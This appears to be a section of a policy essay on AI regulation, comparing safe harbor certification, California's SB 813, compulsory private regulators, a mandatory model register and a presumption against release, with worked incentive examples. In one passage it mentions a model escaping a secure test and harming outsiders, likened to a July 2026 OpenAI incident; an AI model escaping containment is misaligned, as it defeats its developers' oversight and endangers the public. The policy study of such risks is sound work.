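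Three other designs also use a default that developers would want to escape.

| Design | Default | Exit | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Ordinary liability when customers misuse a model | Get a certificate | A private body that the government licenses |
| Registration | Businesses may not use the model | File a confidential description of it | A government registry, which checks that the filing is complete and honest |
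| Presumption against release | The developer may not release the model | Show that it is adequately safe | A regulator, probably with help from outside testers |

### A safe harbor for certified developers

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year and certify it if it met the standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that users caused by misusing its model. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

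The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure test and commits wrongs against outsiders, which is close to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

Ball expects lawsuits to produce poor safety standards, because judges and juries would write them with no particular expertise. He also compares AI with telephones and electricity. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks that making AI developers pay for every misuse would be like charging them for whatever people do with intelligence. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse, while a phone company has no practical way to stop callers from lying. That makes it more reasonable to hold the developer responsible for at least some of the harm.

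A safe harbor also attracts risky firms unless the certifier can tell them from safe ones. Suppose applying for a certificate costs 5, and the certificate removes all the liability in the earlier example. It is worth 10 to the safe firm and 25 to the risky one, because the risky firm has more lawsuits to avoid. The safe firm will apply if its chance of passing is above 50%, but the risky firm will apply if its chance is above 20%. The risky firm therefore has good reason to apply under Ball's scheme, whereas under Fryer's it avoids the auditor.

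If the firms have assets of only 500, the certificate is worth 2 to the safe firm and 5 to the risky one, so neither gains by applying. A developer won't pay much for protection from damages it could never have paid anyway. The safe harbor therefore gives judgment-proof developers little reason to disclose.

Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that, a certified developer might get only a presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection at all. This would preserve liability for the worst accidents, although a catastrophe could still cost more than the developer owns.

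A developer that doesn't know its risk can let the certifier investigate. But if it fails certification, it returns to ordinary liability and plaintiffs may obtain the findings, so a developer that suspects the findings will be bad may prefer not to apply.

Ball would guard against lenient certifiers by letting the government revoke a certifier's license, which removes the protection from every developer it covers. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so revoking one license might remove protection from several of the largest at once. Officials may hesitate to do that, and a certifier that expects this has less to fear from being lenient.

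### How California's safe harbor disappeared

California considered a broader version of the same idea in SB 813. The first version gave developers a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage if a private certifier had approved the model, unless the developer committed intentional misconduct. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored the bill.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, objected that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. It also found the checks on certifiers weak. The attorney general had to consider whether a certifier was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold for independence, and the certifier would audit itself. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified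 to be certifiers, and that it was one of them.

Lawmakers gradually removed the exchange of information for protection. By May 2025, a certificate created only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In October, Fathom was still looking for legislators in other states to propose certification in return for some immunity, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A later version of the California bill would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments of 24 August 2026 that removed the commission and those standards.

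Governor Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors, called "independent verification organizations". These auditors can take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and no developer has to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reported that on the same day Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the state register of AI auditors.

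In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the court that it had an audit, but it can't know in advance how much this will help. For example, if it expects to pay $20 million in damages and an audit costs $3 million, the audit would have to reduce those damages by more than 15% to pay for itself. The clause also covers only audits done to standards identified under the new law, so it may make little difference until the state identifies some.

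SB 813 preserves victims' right to sue, which answers the committee's objection about immunity, but it leaves developers with about the same reason to disclose as before. It may still help by making competent auditors easier to find.

### Private regulators that developers have to hire

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a compulsory system that inspired Ball's voluntary one. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Every firm in the industry would have to hire one of these private regulators, and the regulators would compete on cost and the quality of their methods.

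A private regulator could demand information from its clients, and the government could demand information from the regulator as a condition of its license. Hadfield expects the government to get information more easily from private regulators than from developers, partly because rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's false claims. Competition can also give regulators a reason to be lenient, but one that misses the government's targets can lose its license and all its business. Hadfield concludes that industry would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones.

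That argument works better for common accidents than for rare disasters. A government can count car crashes to see whether a private regulator is doing its job. But if a lax regulator let the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would fall only from about 99% to 98%, so its record would almost certainly look the same as a good regulator's. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and it needs private regulators partly because it lacks the expertise to do that.

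### A register that buyers have to check

Hadfield first proposed a national register of frontier models in July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training data, tests and known risks, and could face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent filings. Only the government would see this information. Hadfield would also penalize businesses that bought access to a model without checking that it was registered, much as employers face penalties for not checking that a worker may legally work in the country.

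Suppose a company could save $10,000 a year by using an unregistered model instead of a registered rival. If the fine for doing so is $200,000 and officials have a 10% chance of catching the company, the expected fine is $20,000, so the company will choose the registered model. The unregistered developer loses a customer even if it is abroad or has no assets to seize. This makes registration more useful than liability when developers are judgment-proof. But registration doesn't compensate victims, and a registered model can still do more harm than its developer can pay for.

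The register would do less to reduce developers' ignorance, because a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say so and still register. Officials could at least use the empty entries to decide where to look first.

The main gap is internal use, because a model that only its developer uses has no buyer to check the register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own work should have to check, and presents the register as a foundation for later rules.

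Registration would also give the government an "off-switch", because suspending a model's registration would stop businesses from using it. Hadfield suggests that officials might suspend registrations when one developer reveals a dangerous capability that others haven't yet tested for. That could protect the public, but it might also discourage developers from disclosing such capabilities.

Suppose a model earns $5 million a day, so a 60-day suspension costs its developer $300 million. The developer has found a dangerous capability and thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will discover it anyway, in which case they would certainly suspend the model. Hiding the capability therefore costs $60 million on average. If officials suspend only 10% of the models whose developers come forward, disclosing costs $30 million on average, and the developer will disclose. If they suspend half, disclosing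 costs $150 million, and the government would need to add a $450 million fine for concealment to make hiding equally expensive. Officials who want developers to report dangers therefore have to treat those that do noticeably better than those that hide them.

### A presumption against release

The strictest of these designs, much like REACH for chemicals, would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until they had shown that it was adequately safe, and would count any doubts against them.

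Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something close to this in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his argument that governments should treat frontier models like airplanes, with a model's release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if it falls short of high standards. A qualified outside tester would examine the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. The rule might burden Anthropic's rivals more, because Anthropic already does much of this testing, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

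This design gives developers the strongest reason to find out about risks, because they can't sell a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. A developer's assets also matter less, since the penalty for saying nothing is lost sales. But if the regulator approves a dangerous model by mistake, the harm can still exceed what the developer can pay. It would therefore make sense to keep liability as well. Guerreiro and colleagues found in their early model that combining testing with liability worked better than testing alone.

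Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) give another reason to examine an AI system before its release in *Regulating Algorithms*. Their example is a bank that uses a lending algorithm. The number of defaults depends on the economy and on who applies as well as on the algorithm, so a regulator that judges only the results may punish the bank for bad luck. Examining the algorithm itself avoids this and can prevent harm, but it may cost the regulator much more than counting defaults. The regulator could save money by examining the algorithm only after something went wrong, but that would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

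The strongest objection is that developers may be unable to prove what the regulator asks, because failing to find a danger doesn't rule it out. No advanced model will pass if the regulator demands proof, but the presumption becomes a formality if it accepts whatever evidence developers usually have. The law would have to say which tests count and how much remaining risk is acceptable, and lawmakers know less about both than developers do.

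A presumption against release could also lead developers to keep their strongest models for internal use. A company that can't sell a model can still use it to write code or design the next one. Unless the rule also covered internal deployment, it would keep the model from customers but still allow some of the most worrying uses.

### When the regulator is slow or wrong

A harsh default is expensive if the regulator is slow to release safe models from it. Suppose a new model is worth $20 million a day more to its developer and customers than the old one. A 90-day review then costs them $1.8 billion. Suppose also that a dangerous model would do $400 billion of harm, and that the review catches half of the dangerous ones.

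| Review | Cost of the review | Chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, catches half of dangerous models | $0.6 billion | 0.3% |
| 90 days, catches half | $1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| 90 days, catches a tenth | $1.8 billion | 4.5% |
| 90 days, catches half, but blocks one safe model in ten for a further year | About $2.5 billion | About 1.3% |

In these figures, being bad at detecting dangerous models weakens the case for a review more than blocking some safe ones does. Whether a review is worthwhile also depends heavily on how likely a frontier model is to be this dangerous, which nobody knows. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 50 would accept most of these reviews, while someone who thinks it is one in 10,000 would reject them all.

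A regulator's mistakes also weaken the incentive to disclose. If approvals seem to depend little on the evidence, a developer has less reason to pay for good tests and more reason to spend the money on lobbying. The regulator can limit this by publishing its criteria and explaining its refusals.

The regulator may have little reason to hurry, because it is blamed for a disaster but doesn't bear the losses from a delay. Automatic approval after a deadline, as the American AI Security Act would allow, limits the delay but rewards developers for withholding evidence. A better compromise may be to let a developer sell to a limited number of users while the review continues, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy. The developer would still want to produce the evidence, because it couldn't sell to everyone otherwise, and a slow regulator would do less damage.
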